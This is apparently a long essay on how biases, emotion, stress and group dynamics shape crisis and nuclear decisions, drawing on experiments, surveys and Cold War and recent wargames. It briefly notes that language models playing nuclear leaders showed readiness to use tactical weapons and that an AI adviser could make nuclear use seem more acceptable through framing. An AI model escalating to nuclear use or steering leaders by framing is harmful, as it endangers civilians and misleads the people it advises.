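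The experiments behind the list did not involve conflict, so Kahneman and Renshon offer the link to crises as a hypothesis for historians to check. They found no deep reason for the pattern and claim only that it is intriguing.

### Four biases and the crises they resemble

People tend to overrate their own abilities and prospects. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, but only about a third succeed. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, senior members of the Bush administration assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country once they had toppled Saddam Hussein. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) says that these officials put little systematic effort into assessing the long-term risks.

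Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In a classroom experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 on average to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and cash valued it at $3.50. In arms talks, each side counts its own cuts as losses and the other side's as gains, so an equal 10% cut can look unfair to both. Experiments also support prospect theory's claim that people gamble to avoid losses. Most would rather face a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for sure, although the two cost the same on average.

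Kahneman and Renshon suggest that people get used to gains faster than to losses. After a war has moved a border, both countries may therefore feel that the land is theirs and that giving it up would be a loss. The Sinai Peninsula seems to be an example. Israel took it from Egypt in 1967, and Egypt went to war in 1973 to recover it. Israeli hawks later opposed returning it because it would be valuable in another war. Kahneman and Renshon think the hawks neglected how much returning it would lower the chance of such a war.

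A third bias, the fundamental attribution error, is the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. In 1967 Jones and Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Readers who knew the writer had not chosen which side to argue still thought the essay reflected the writer's own opinion. In October 1962 Kennedy's advisers made a similar mistake when they gave little thought to whether Khrushchev was trying to protect Cuba from an American attack. More thought does not necessarily help. In a computer game, players who spent several minutes imagining the others' motives and strategies became more suspicious of them.

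People also discount an offer because an opponent made it. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they believed that Palestinians had written it. On 27 October 1962 most of Kennedy's advisers opposed Khrushchev's proposal to trade the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey, although some of them had suggested such a trade the week before. They also worried about how America's allies would react, so the source of the offer may not have been why they opposed it.

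### Biases that favour caution

Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge exceptions. In the 1930s, many politicians excused Hitler's actions as a response to the Treaty of Versailles, and they would have done better to pay more attention to his character. Leaders can also be too optimistic about talks.

Loss aversion can favour peace. People tend to stick with what they have, and most prefer a sure gain of $850 to a 90% chance of winning $1,000. A government that is satisfied with what it has should therefore be reluctant to risk it for more. The bias becomes dangerous when a government thinks it is already losing, or when two governments both regard the same thing as theirs.

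The wording of a question can also determine whether people overestimate or underestimate a threat. Friedman gave officials one of two opposite questions, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or the reverse. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of 280 pairs. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. If so, officials will overestimate the danger when they ask how likely a rival is to attack and underestimate it when they ask how likely the rival is to hold back. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for nuclear centrifuges, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that asking about several explanations at once would have reduced the error.

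Given these exceptions, Kahneman and Renshon's claim is still plausible for disputes that are already hostile, where leaders distrust each other and count every concession as a loss. It is weaker for a government deciding whether to start a dispute.

### Overconfidence in a wargame and at staff colleges

Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2006) looked for a direct link between overconfidence and attack. They recruited about 200 people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, some of them students, to lead fictional countries through a six-round game. Before playing, everyone predicted how they would rank among the players. In each round they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their country's wealth between its military, infrastructure and reserves. They expected a bonus for winning. Kahneman and Renshon report that players generally overrated themselves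 and that those who attacked without provocation were especially overconfident, although this link was statistically significant only among men.

The experimenters did not control how confident participants were. Someone who enjoys fighting might both predict success and attack, without the prediction causing the attack. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) found a similar association when they asked people how they would respond to imaginary crises, including a hostage-taking and a coup, but that study has the same weakness.

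The 2006 study also measured testosterone, but could not separate its influence from that of other differences between men and women. In a later large trial, researchers randomly assigned men to receive a single dose of testosterone or a placebo. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* reports no detectable effect on risk aversion, loss aversion or behaviour in bargaining games. This makes testosterone a less likely explanation, although the trial did not include a wargame.

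The best evidence that officials are overconfident comes from Friedman, who surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending courses at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, mostly about current military, economic and political facts, giving the chance that each was true. When officials said 90%, the statement was true only 57% of the time, and when they said 10%, it was true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

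Friedman scored each person by the average squared gap between the probability they gave each statement and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A perfect score is 0, and a machine that answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25. The statements that officials thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the advantage this knowledge gave them.

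A randomly chosen group of officials first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). The reading helped, but they still scored worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

Real assessments may be better than these quick survey answers. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. Friedman accepts that officials put less effort into a survey than into real work, but argues that first impressions shape later analysis and that crises often leave no time for more than first impressions. Officials were more overconfident about future events than about current facts, although the questions about the future may have been harder.

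### Fear and anger

Experiments on emotion and risk have mainly found that fear and anger, although both unpleasant, affect judgement differently. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and preferred gambles. This was true both of people naturally prone to fear or anger and of people the experimenters had made afraid or angry. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

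Lerner and Keltner propose that each emotion comes with a view of the world, which people then apply to other judgements. Angry people feel certain about what has happened and able to control what comes next, while frightened people feel neither. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* recounts a national survey of Americans soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which researchers made some people angry and others afraid. The angry group put lower odds on both terrorism and routine risks than the frightened group did.

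If people judge opponents in the same way, an angry leader would act like the overconfident state in bargaining theory, which risks war by making a low offer. A frightened leader would act like the timid state, which concedes more than it needs to for peace. Removing emotion would then make war less likely when the leader is angry, but could make it more likely when the leader is frightened.

Later experiments make the pattern less certain. *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals* (She, Eimontaite and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier studies of risky choices had contradicted one another. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) induced anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state in 307 students and then measured their willingness to take risks. The neutral group scored lowest, and emotion in general raised scores, which does not fit the idea that fear makes people cautious.

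In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, volunteers looked at pictures of frightened or angry faces before choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble. Fear made them more cautious and anger made them bolder, but only when the experimenters described the options as gains. This limit matters because leaders in a crisis usually see themselves as facing losses. Khrushchev, for example, feared losing Cuba but still gambled to keep it.

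The most careful test so far is a registered replication, in which reviewers approve the methods before they know the results. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendić and Feldman, 2025) repeated Lerner and Keltner's work and added hope. Hope is pleasant but, like fear, involves uncertainty and little control, so the theory implies that it should affect risk judgements much as fear does. The results for hope did not support the theory. Chambers (2024) recommended the study after peer review and judged its overall support for the theory to be mixed, as the title *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* indicates. The experiments still give good reason to distinguish between emotions, but they are not enough to predict a frightened leader's choice with confidence.

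### Bargaining while agitated

Strong emotion can also stop people from thinking ahead, which may prevent some wars. A commitment problem leads to preventive war only if the leaders of the declining state work out what their opponent will do later and reason backwards to what they should do now.

Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017), in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, ran two laboratory bargaining experiments to test how emotional arousal affects commitment problems. They measured arousal by skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. As theory predicts, players rejected offers when they expected their opponent to grow stronger. But when the expected shift in power was large, aroused players were less able to anticipate later moves and work back from them to a decision, which suggests that they are less prone to commitment problems.

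A calm and far-sighted player would therefore be more likely to start a preventive war. In the two-year example from bargaining theory, B could have kept the peace for the time being if it had been too agitated to think about next year. The second experiment imitated institutions that solve commitment problems, which also helped. Such institutions would reduce the danger without requiring anyone to reason badly.

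Skin conductance measures how aroused people are but not whether they are angry or afraid, which can matter in a negotiation. *Can Nervous Nelly Negotiate?* (2011) reports four studies in which anxious people expected less, made lower first offers, responded faster, left negotiations sooner and earned less. In a crisis, low demands might keep the peace, but leaving the talks early might not. Brown and Curhan, in *The Polarizing Effect of Arousal on Negotiation*, found that physical arousal hurt people who disliked negotiating and helped those who liked it.

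### How much stress is too much

In a 1986 review of the research, George described the link between stress and performance as an inverted U. As stress rises from a low level, people become more alert, search harder for information and weigh it better. Beyond some point, their attention narrows. They overlook parts of the situation, fall back on solutions that worked before, resist unwelcome information and stop searching too early. On this account, removing all stress from human decision-makers would make them less alert.

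The turning point varies from person to person, and for the same person it varies by task and even by attempt. Working in a group can also change it. During the Cuban crisis, according to an official who spoke to George in 1984, two important members of Kennedy's advisory group became passive and could not do their jobs. Others noticed and took over. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, came close to a physical and emotional collapse after the Suez invasion failed in 1956. Colleagues can respond to breakdowns this visible, but they may not notice when an adviser who seems fine has stopped considering alternatives.

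The inverted U is hard to test on real leaders because one can always attribute a good decision to moderate stress and a bad one to too much. Detailed case studies led by the political scientist Michael Brecher found that the quality of decisions often held up or improved during crises. But George points out that the researchers had no direct measure of each leader's stress, so they could not easily tell moderate from severe stress.

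### Patients who lose emotional signals

Some people with brain damage reason normally but make bad decisions. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt little emotion, could spend hours on trivial choices, and lost his job, savings and marriage. Damasio argued that bodily feelings normally steer people away from options that have turned out badly before, and that Elliot no longer had these warnings.

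Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) tested the idea with a card game. Two decks paid $100 a card but included penalties so large that players lost $250 overall for every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card, but players gained $250 overall for every ten cards. Healthy players gradually moved to the second pair, while patients with damage like Elliot's kept returning to the first. In a 1997 experiment, healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such response, and some kept choosing badly after they had worked out which decks were bad.

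Critics have found simpler explanations. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more closely and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so they may not have needed a bodily signal. Fellows and Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn an early preference for them. When they reordered the cards so that losses came early, patients with this damage did as well as healthy people.

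Losing emotional signals can even help. Baba Shiv and colleagues (2005) gave people $20 and twenty chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss that paid either $2.50 or nothing. Each bet was worth $1.25 on average, so betting every time was the best policy. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84% of rounds, against 58% for healthy people, who became more cautious after losing. But Koenigs and Tranel (2007) found that patients with damage like Elliot's were more likely than others to reject unfair offers of money, even though refusing left them with nothing. Brain damage therefore does not remove emotion cleanly, and such patients are a poor model of a perfectly calm negotiator. A machine that never had emotions might also learn to avoid bad options in some other way.

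### From the laboratory to heads of government

Most of the subjects in these experiments were students or other volunteers who played for small sums and answered to no one for the result. This seems to matter less for biases than one might expect. Friedman's officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone to several common errors as other citizens, and more inclined to persist with a failing policy because they had already spent money on it. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 experimental results from elites with matching results from the public and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two groups.

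There is much less evidence of this kind about emotion. A picture of a frightened face does not affect a volunteer the way thirteen days of possible nuclear war affected Kennedy, and no experimenter could ethically recreate that experience. Being accountable could make real leaders more careful than students, but it could also give them other fears, such as Kennedy's fear of impeachment. Leaders also decide with advisers, who may correct or reinforce their biases.

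Practice can remove some biases. Kahneman and Renshon note that people with long experience of trading sports memorabilia showed little of the loss aversion that students showed about giving up their mugs. But those traders had made many similar deals and seen how they turned out, while few leaders face more than one nuclear crisis.

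## Why people hold back from nuclear use: surveys and professional wargames

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, although nuclear-armed states have lost wars to opponents without them. If leaders held back because they expected terrible consequences, a machine that could forecast those consequences might hold back too, but if they held back because the idea horrified them, a machine without feelings might not.

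### Five explanations

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald set out the moral explanation in her book *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argues that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki people came to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate, and that this restrained American officials who considered using them against North Korea, China and North Vietnam. The taboo could restrain even officials who did not find the weapons abhorrent, because they faced a public that did.

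The rival explanations do not require a leader to have moral qualms about nuclear weapons. Deterrence is the fear that the enemy or its allies might strike back. Practicality is the judgment that nuclear weapons would not do the job, or that conventional ones would do it as well. A leader may also worry about setting a precedent that encourages other states to use nuclear weapons later, or about damaging the country's reputation. The concern for reputation depends indirectly on the taboo, since a leader without moral qualms can still fear the anger of people who have them.

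The long absence of nuclear use fits all five explanations, and as evidence it has the same survivorship problem as the Cuban crisis. Researchers have therefore used surveys and wargames to study what people choose and what reasons they give.

### What the public would accept

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory that was working on nuclear weapons. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed. Opponents of the nuclear strike seemed to worry mainly that it would set a precedent other states might follow against America or its allies. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them largely by their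 military usefulness.

Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) adapted the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran has started a war with the United States, and the president can either continue a ground invasion in which 20,000 more American soldiers would die, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 67% of respondents preferred a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians over continuing the invasion, while 55.6% preferred a nuclear bombing with the same death toll. The gap of about 11 points is a rough measure of how much people object to nuclear weapons apart from the number of people they kill.

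Washington Monthly reports that almost half of respondents still preferred the nuclear strike when it would kill 2 million civilians, and that even more would go along with a president who had already decided on it. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60% would approve of killing the 2 million, and called public support for sparing civilians "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war."

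Joshua Schwartz ran similar experiments in the United States and India and described them in Lawfare. Between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use. Support was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack than when the respondent's own country did. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so these respondents, like those asked about Iran, had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation.

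Other researchers have found that public attitudes shift towards restraint more easily than these results suggest. Support for bombing the Iranian city fell when Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded respondents of the legal and ethical norms against attacking civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells got a similar result by vividly describing the aftermath of a nuclear explosion. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found little support among Americans, Japanese and South Koreans for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation.

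Carpenter now directs the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The lab surveyed Americans after Donald Trump returned to office. According to UMass Amherst, 83% said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a civilian area, and the figure was the same among people with military training. Carpenter thinks the taboo may be getting stronger.

Sagan and Valentino's 60% and Carpenter's 83% are compatible if many people hold a principle they would abandon in a war. The question about the law does not mention soldiers whom a strike might save. A leader in a crisis would face a choice more like the one in the Iran scenario, although advisers could also remind them of the law.

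### Soldiers' lives and the "better" bomb

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, the 2026 study by Paul Slovic and colleagues, used the Iran scenario again but varied how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued. When the scenario did not mention military deaths, 13.8% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. More than a fifth preferred it when it would save 100 soldiers, and half did when it would save 40,000. For a strike that would kill 2 million civilians, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

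When few soldiers were at risk, support was about the same whether the bomb would kill 100,000 people or 2 million. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

They also tested what happens when people see more than one nuclear option. One group first considered the strike that would kill 2 million, and 27.6% preferred it to the ground war. The researchers then added a second possible target, where 100,000 would die. One respondent called this smaller strike "kind of like a bargain," and support for bombing one target or the other rose to 40%.

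Part of this rise can be explained without bias, because someone who refuses to kill 2 million people can consistently agree to kill 100,000. But in another group, which considered the smaller strike first and then chose among the same three options, only 32.2% wanted either strike. The gap of about eight points suggests that the bomb people saw first influenced their choice. It also suggests that a human or AI adviser could make nuclear use more acceptable by how it presents the options.

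### The Pentagon's wargames

Members of the public will never decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied people closer to that decision. He used records of 26 American political-military wargames held between 1958 and 1972, some against nuclear-armed opponents and some not. The players included senior officials and military officers, among them McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson.

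In SIGMA II-65, a Pentagon game, officers from lieutenant colonel to major general played alongside civilians of similar standing. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, the game took a week in July 1965 and had three moves, after which senior officials watched a video summary and discussed it. The agency usually also held three or four games a year for more senior players, up to cabinet level.

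Some wargame players thought the games came close to the real thing, even though they knew no one would die. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, repeats a remark that John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, made during the Cuban missile crisis: "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are." Thomas Schelling had designed a set of games for the government a few months earlier.

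After each game the players explained their decisions, and Pauly searched the records for the reasons they gave for not using nuclear weapons. He classified a remark about retaliation as deterrence, for example, and a remark that the weapons had no tactical use as practicality. Several reasons could appear in one game.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it | Games in which it was the only reason |
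|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | 1 | 0 |

Wargame players rarely mentioned precedent or ethics, though precedent seemed to be the main worry among members of the public who opposed nuclear use in *Atomic Aversion*. Ludvik thinks that if decision-makers had internalized the nuclear taboo, the records would contain clear references to it.

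Ludvik also points out that only deterrence and practicality ever appeared as the sole reason for holding back, so the records cannot show whether reputation, ethics or precedent would have been enough to stop anyone. He considers about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In a 1972 game called EPSILON, players said that nuclear weapons had no real role in the limited action they faced, and that nobody could promise the conflict would not escalate. Pauly coded this as deterrence, but Ludvik thinks it could also have counted as practicality. In another game, DETEX, players could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Pauly coded that as ambiguous, though it sounds like practicality.

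Ludvik's more serious complaint is that the study gives too little detail about the scenarios. It describes one game, POLEX I, only as a "Poland crisis". That could mean a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc, in which nuclear restraint would need explaining. It could also mean something like the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene. In that case the players' restraint would reveal very little about their attitude to nuclear weapons.

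Recoding the disputed games would mostly move them between deterrence and practicality, and ethics would still not be a common reason. The larger uncertainty is whether players said everything they felt. An officer who finds a nuclear strike repulsive may tell colleagues that it would look bad abroad, because that argument is easier to make in a military meeting. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) points out that many people at the RAND Corporation, where political-military games developed in the 1950s, had fled or lived through the Second World War. It treats the physical play of those games as essential to understanding their ethics, in contrast to the computer-based games that RAND developed soon afterwards.

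A very strong taboo might also leave few traces, since people rarely argue against something nobody would consider. But that explanation does not fit a game like DETEX. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and fairly safe, and the players considered using them but decided against it because they did not expect it to work.

### Were senior players more careful?

Pauly also found that senior players were much more cautious than the undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. Ludvik takes this as a warning against using public surveys to explain what leaders do. Comparisons of elites and the public on other questions have usually found smaller differences, but nuclear use may be an exception. The senior officials had thought about nuclear war for years, and some had dealt with real crises. The students may also have found it easier to treat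 the exercise as a game. If experience made the officials careful, their restraint was at least partly learned.

Officials do not always show such restraint in surveys. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers asked American government employees in policy roles to imagine advising the president after an Iranian chemical attack on US troops. The president could order a nuclear strike or a conventional one that was less likely to destroy Iran's chemical weapons. Of the employees who read that the public opposed a nuclear strike, 34% said they were likely to recommend one, compared with 57% of those who read that the public supported it. Among British members of parliament, the figures were 19% and 35%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

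Most of these employees were less senior than Pauly's players, and they answered alone rather than after a week of argument with colleagues. Even so, their answers suggest that fear for their reputations restrains officials only while they expect the public to disapprove.

### Games in which players went nuclear

Players in recent professional games have used nuclear weapons fairly often. The Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran fifteen iterations of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. The players came from the American national security community, and members of the intelligence agencies played China. Cancian (2025) reports in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* that seven of the China teams used nuclear weapons.

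The danger was greatest when an invasion was failing. China's teams usually got ashore without much trouble, but then lost ships and ran short of supplies. By the third to fifth week, some had to choose between a poor settlement, probable defeat and gambling on nuclear weapons. The teams that used nuclear weapons knew that the United States could do catastrophic damage in return. Some games with nuclear use ended in a ceasefire and others in global nuclear war. The scale of the escalation surprised both the players and the game's designers.

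Cancian warns against treating nuclear use in seven of fifteen games as a probability. The designers wanted to study the military logic of nuclear use, so they cast the players as operational commanders and played down politics. A real president or party leader might have refused to use nuclear weapons out of fear of escalation or moral condemnation. *Politically Unthinkable* criticizes nuclear scenarios more broadly because they so often lead to nuclear use when real crises have not. It argues that designers should include the political obstacles leaders face.

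Senior officials have also practised nuclear use. In February 2020 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, took part in an exercise in which Russia used a nuclear weapon and the United States replied with a low-yield one. Former officials who had played in such exercises told The Cipher Brief (*The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real*) that the games often stop after the first exchange because nobody can predict, or wants to predict, what would happen next. When a game stops there, the players don't see the consequences that are supposed to restrain them.

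Low-yield and more accurate weapons weaken some reasons for restraint more than others. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that if leaders hold back because of a taboo, they should keep holding back when the weapons become more precise. But if they hold back because nuclear weapons kill too many civilians for too little military gain, a small, accurate weapon removes much of the objection. Language models playing nuclear leaders have shown a similar readiness to use tactical weapons.

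### Confidence, fear and cyberattacks

Many analysts have worried that a threat to a country's nuclear command system would frighten its leaders into firing first, before they lost the ability to fire. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this with 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Teams acted as the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another one. Some teams learned that they had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, some that their own system had a weakness, some both, and some neither.

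Players' uncertainty and fear about their own team's system gave them no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because teams that had a secret cyberattack tended to trust it, which encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. An enemy that detected the attack might then fire its weapons while it still could.

A weakness in a team's own system also encouraged players to give subordinates advance authority to launch, or to automate the response. Both steps make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by cutting off the leadership, but they make an accidental launch more likely. The players were willing to weaken human control to protect deterrence, much as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

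These results fit the laboratory evidence that overconfidence is common. They also suggest that an adviser who gave accurate odds of a cyberattack working could make a crisis safer. A system that overstated its certainty would do harm in the same judgment where human players already made mistakes.

### Would a calculating machine hold back?

Suppose a government is losing a conventional war, and defeat would mean a loss of 40. A nuclear strike would reduce the loss to 10 if the enemy did not retaliate, but raise it to 1,000 if the enemy did. If r is the chance of retaliation, the expected loss from striking is 10(1 − r) + 1,000r. That is less than 40 only when r is below about 3%, so a machine that minimizes expected loss would almost always hold back.

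If defeat counts as a loss of 400, perhaps because the government would fall and its leaders might die, the strike looks better whenever r is below about 39%, and the same machine might launch. The China teams that faced a failing invasion were in a similar position, and they did not need to be angry or confused to take that risk.

Horror can be counted as an extra loss. If a leader values using a nuclear weapon at minus 50, whatever happens afterwards, then in the first case the leader will not strike even an enemy that is certain not to retaliate, because striking means a loss of 60 and defeat a loss of only 40. In the second case, the extra loss of 50 lowers the threshold for r only from 39% to 34%. Horror of this size makes the most difference when the enemy cannot hit back and the stakes are modest. A taboo in the strict sense would work differently, since someone who holds it would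 refuse to weigh these losses at all.

Most of the reasons Pauly's players gave could also restrain a machine. It could estimate the risk of retaliation, judge whether a weapon would work and predict how other governments would react. But somebody would have to give it goals that value its country's reputation and distant future, and its restraint would disappear if it expected a victory with few losses and little risk. The Iran surveys show that many people would also abandon their restraint in that case.

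### Is fear of retaliation an emotion?

People who fear retaliation estimate that the enemy may strike back and do terrible damage, and they usually also feel dread. A machine could make the same estimate without the dread. The wargame records do not distinguish the two, because a terrified player and a calm one might both say that the enemy would retaliate, and Pauly would code both remarks as deterrence.

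One way to distinguish calculation from dread would be to vary the likelihood or severity of retaliation. Someone who is calculating should become bolder as either falls, while someone driven by dread may not. In the Taiwan games, it made no difference to the China teams whether 300 or 1,000 American warheads might hit their country. That looks like dread or numbness, but a calculating leader who considered the loss of even a few cities intolerable would behave the same way. Koch and Wells provide stronger evidence that feeling plays a part. They found that vivid descriptions of a nuclear explosion lowered support for using nuclear weapons. A machine that already had the casualty figures might not respond to such descriptions.

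Pauly and McDermott argue that nuclear threats are believable because the leader making them might lose self-control. If so, even a purely calculated fear of retaliation can depend on the other leader's emotions. A machine without emotions, facing an angry president, could include that anger in its estimate of the risk of retaliation and hold back.

Moral feeling does not always favour restraint. In Slovic and colleagues' study, about 70% of the people who consistently chose the ground war considered their decision virtuous, as did about 65% of those who supported a nuclear strike. Some strike supporters wanted to protect soldiers, while others were angry and wanted to punish Iran. People with the most punitive views on matters such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those with the least punitive views. A decision-maker without moral emotions would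 lack both this anger and the horror that made other respondents refuse to kill civilians under any circumstances. About 70% of all choices were for the ground war, but people gave both practical and moral reasons for them, so the figure does not show how many would have chosen differently without that horror.

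## Groups, bureaucracies and AI advisers as dissenters

A leader in a crisis rarely decides alone, so correcting one person's bias may change little. Suppose ten advisers each overrate the chance of an enemy attack by 20 percentage points, and the leader acts on their average estimate. If an accurate AI system replaces one of the ten, the average is still 18 points too high. The system would matter more if the other advisers adopted its estimate, or if the leader gave it more weight than theirs.

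### One blockade, three explanations

Analysts usually explain foreign policy as if a country were one person choosing the best means to a goal. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) uses this model and two others to explain why the United States blockaded Cuba in October 1962.

Under the rational actor model, the blockade was the best of six options. Doing nothing or going to the United Nations would have left the missiles in place. A secret approach to Castro would have been pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An air strike or an invasion would have killed Soviet soldiers and invited an attack on Berlin or Turkey. A blockade showed resolve, left the next move to Khrushchev and confined any clash to waters where the US Navy was far stronger.

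The organisational model holds that large organisations do what they have rehearsed. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force, which already had plans for dealing with Castro, offered at least 500 sorties against missile sites, airports, storage depots and artillery. It ruled out anything smaller because it classed the missiles as "mobile". In the second week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling them would take six days, but by then the blockade was in force. Routine also affected when the crisis began. Officials approved a flight over western Cuba on 4 October, but the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly it, and the plane did not photograph the missiles until 14 October.

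In the model of bureaucratic politics, a government's actions result from bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, opposed a surprise attack and scribbled a note comparing himself to Tojo, Japan's prime minister, planning Pearl Harbor. McNamara, the defense secretary, argued for a blockade, and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen sided with them. The president trusted these three more than the air strike's supporters, who included the military chiefs and the head of the CIA. Allison thinks that who supported the strike affected the decision more than how they argued for it.

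Allison admits that the account of the bargaining is tentative, since it relies heavily on participants' recollections. But an AI adviser would have quite different work to do under each of the three models. If governments were rational actors, better estimates would be enough. If organisations set the options, somebody also has to question those options, for instance by asking how long a "mobile" missile takes to move. If officials bargain over the decision, even a correct answer needs support from powerful officials.

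The Air Force's mistake also helped the supporters of the blockade. Allison lists it among several coincidences without which Kennedy might have ordered the air strike. An adviser who corrected the mistake in the first week would have removed one of the main arguments against bombing Cuba, where Soviet troops had tactical nuclear weapons that Washington didn't know about.

### Groupthink

In April 1961, eighteen months before the missile crisis, Kennedy approved a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within days. Kennedy's advisers had assumed that the United States could hide its part in the invasion and that a few obsolete bombers would destroy Castro's air force. The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know why none of these able people had challenged the assumptions.

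In *Groupthink*, Janis blames the group more than its members. Groupthink occurs when a close-knit group wants agreement so much that it stops appraising alternatives realistically. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and see the enemy as evil, weak or stupid. They press doubters to conform, keep quiet about their own doubts and mistake silence for consent. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and shield the leader from unwelcome information.

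The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, attacked the invasion plan in a memorandum but said little in meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a party and told him that the president had decided and everyone should now help. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. Janis thought such visible pressure was less dangerous than members of a friendly group coming to believe in its plan without being pushed.

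Janis contrasted this failure with ExComm, the committee that advised Kennedy during the missile crisis. Many of the same people took part, but Kennedy had changed the procedure. He encouraged members to question matters outside their own departments, brought in outside experts, had subgroups work separately and stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely. If Janis was right, better procedures can improve a group's judgement without changing anybody's personality.

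Allison's account of the same committee is less flattering. On 19 October, while the military chiefs were still pressing for an air strike, the president told his brother and Sorensen to "pull the group together quickly". Robert Kennedy then told the others that the president could not possibly order an air strike. Dean Acheson, who had led the case for the strike, stopped attending. The next day Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, proposed trading the American missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. The president rejected the idea and others attacked it sharply, though a week later he secretly offered much the same trade. ExComm considered more options than the Bay of Pigs group had, but it too accepted a military planner's claim without checking it.

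Later tests have only partly supported Janis's theory. Philip Tetlock compared public statements from the decisions Janis had blamed on groupthink with statements from two successes, ExComm and the Marshall Plan. In the groupthink cases, leaders described issues more simplistically and praised their own side more, as Janis would predict, but they did not stereotype their opponents more. Leaders simplify when they speak in public, so these statements are weak evidence of how they reasoned in private.

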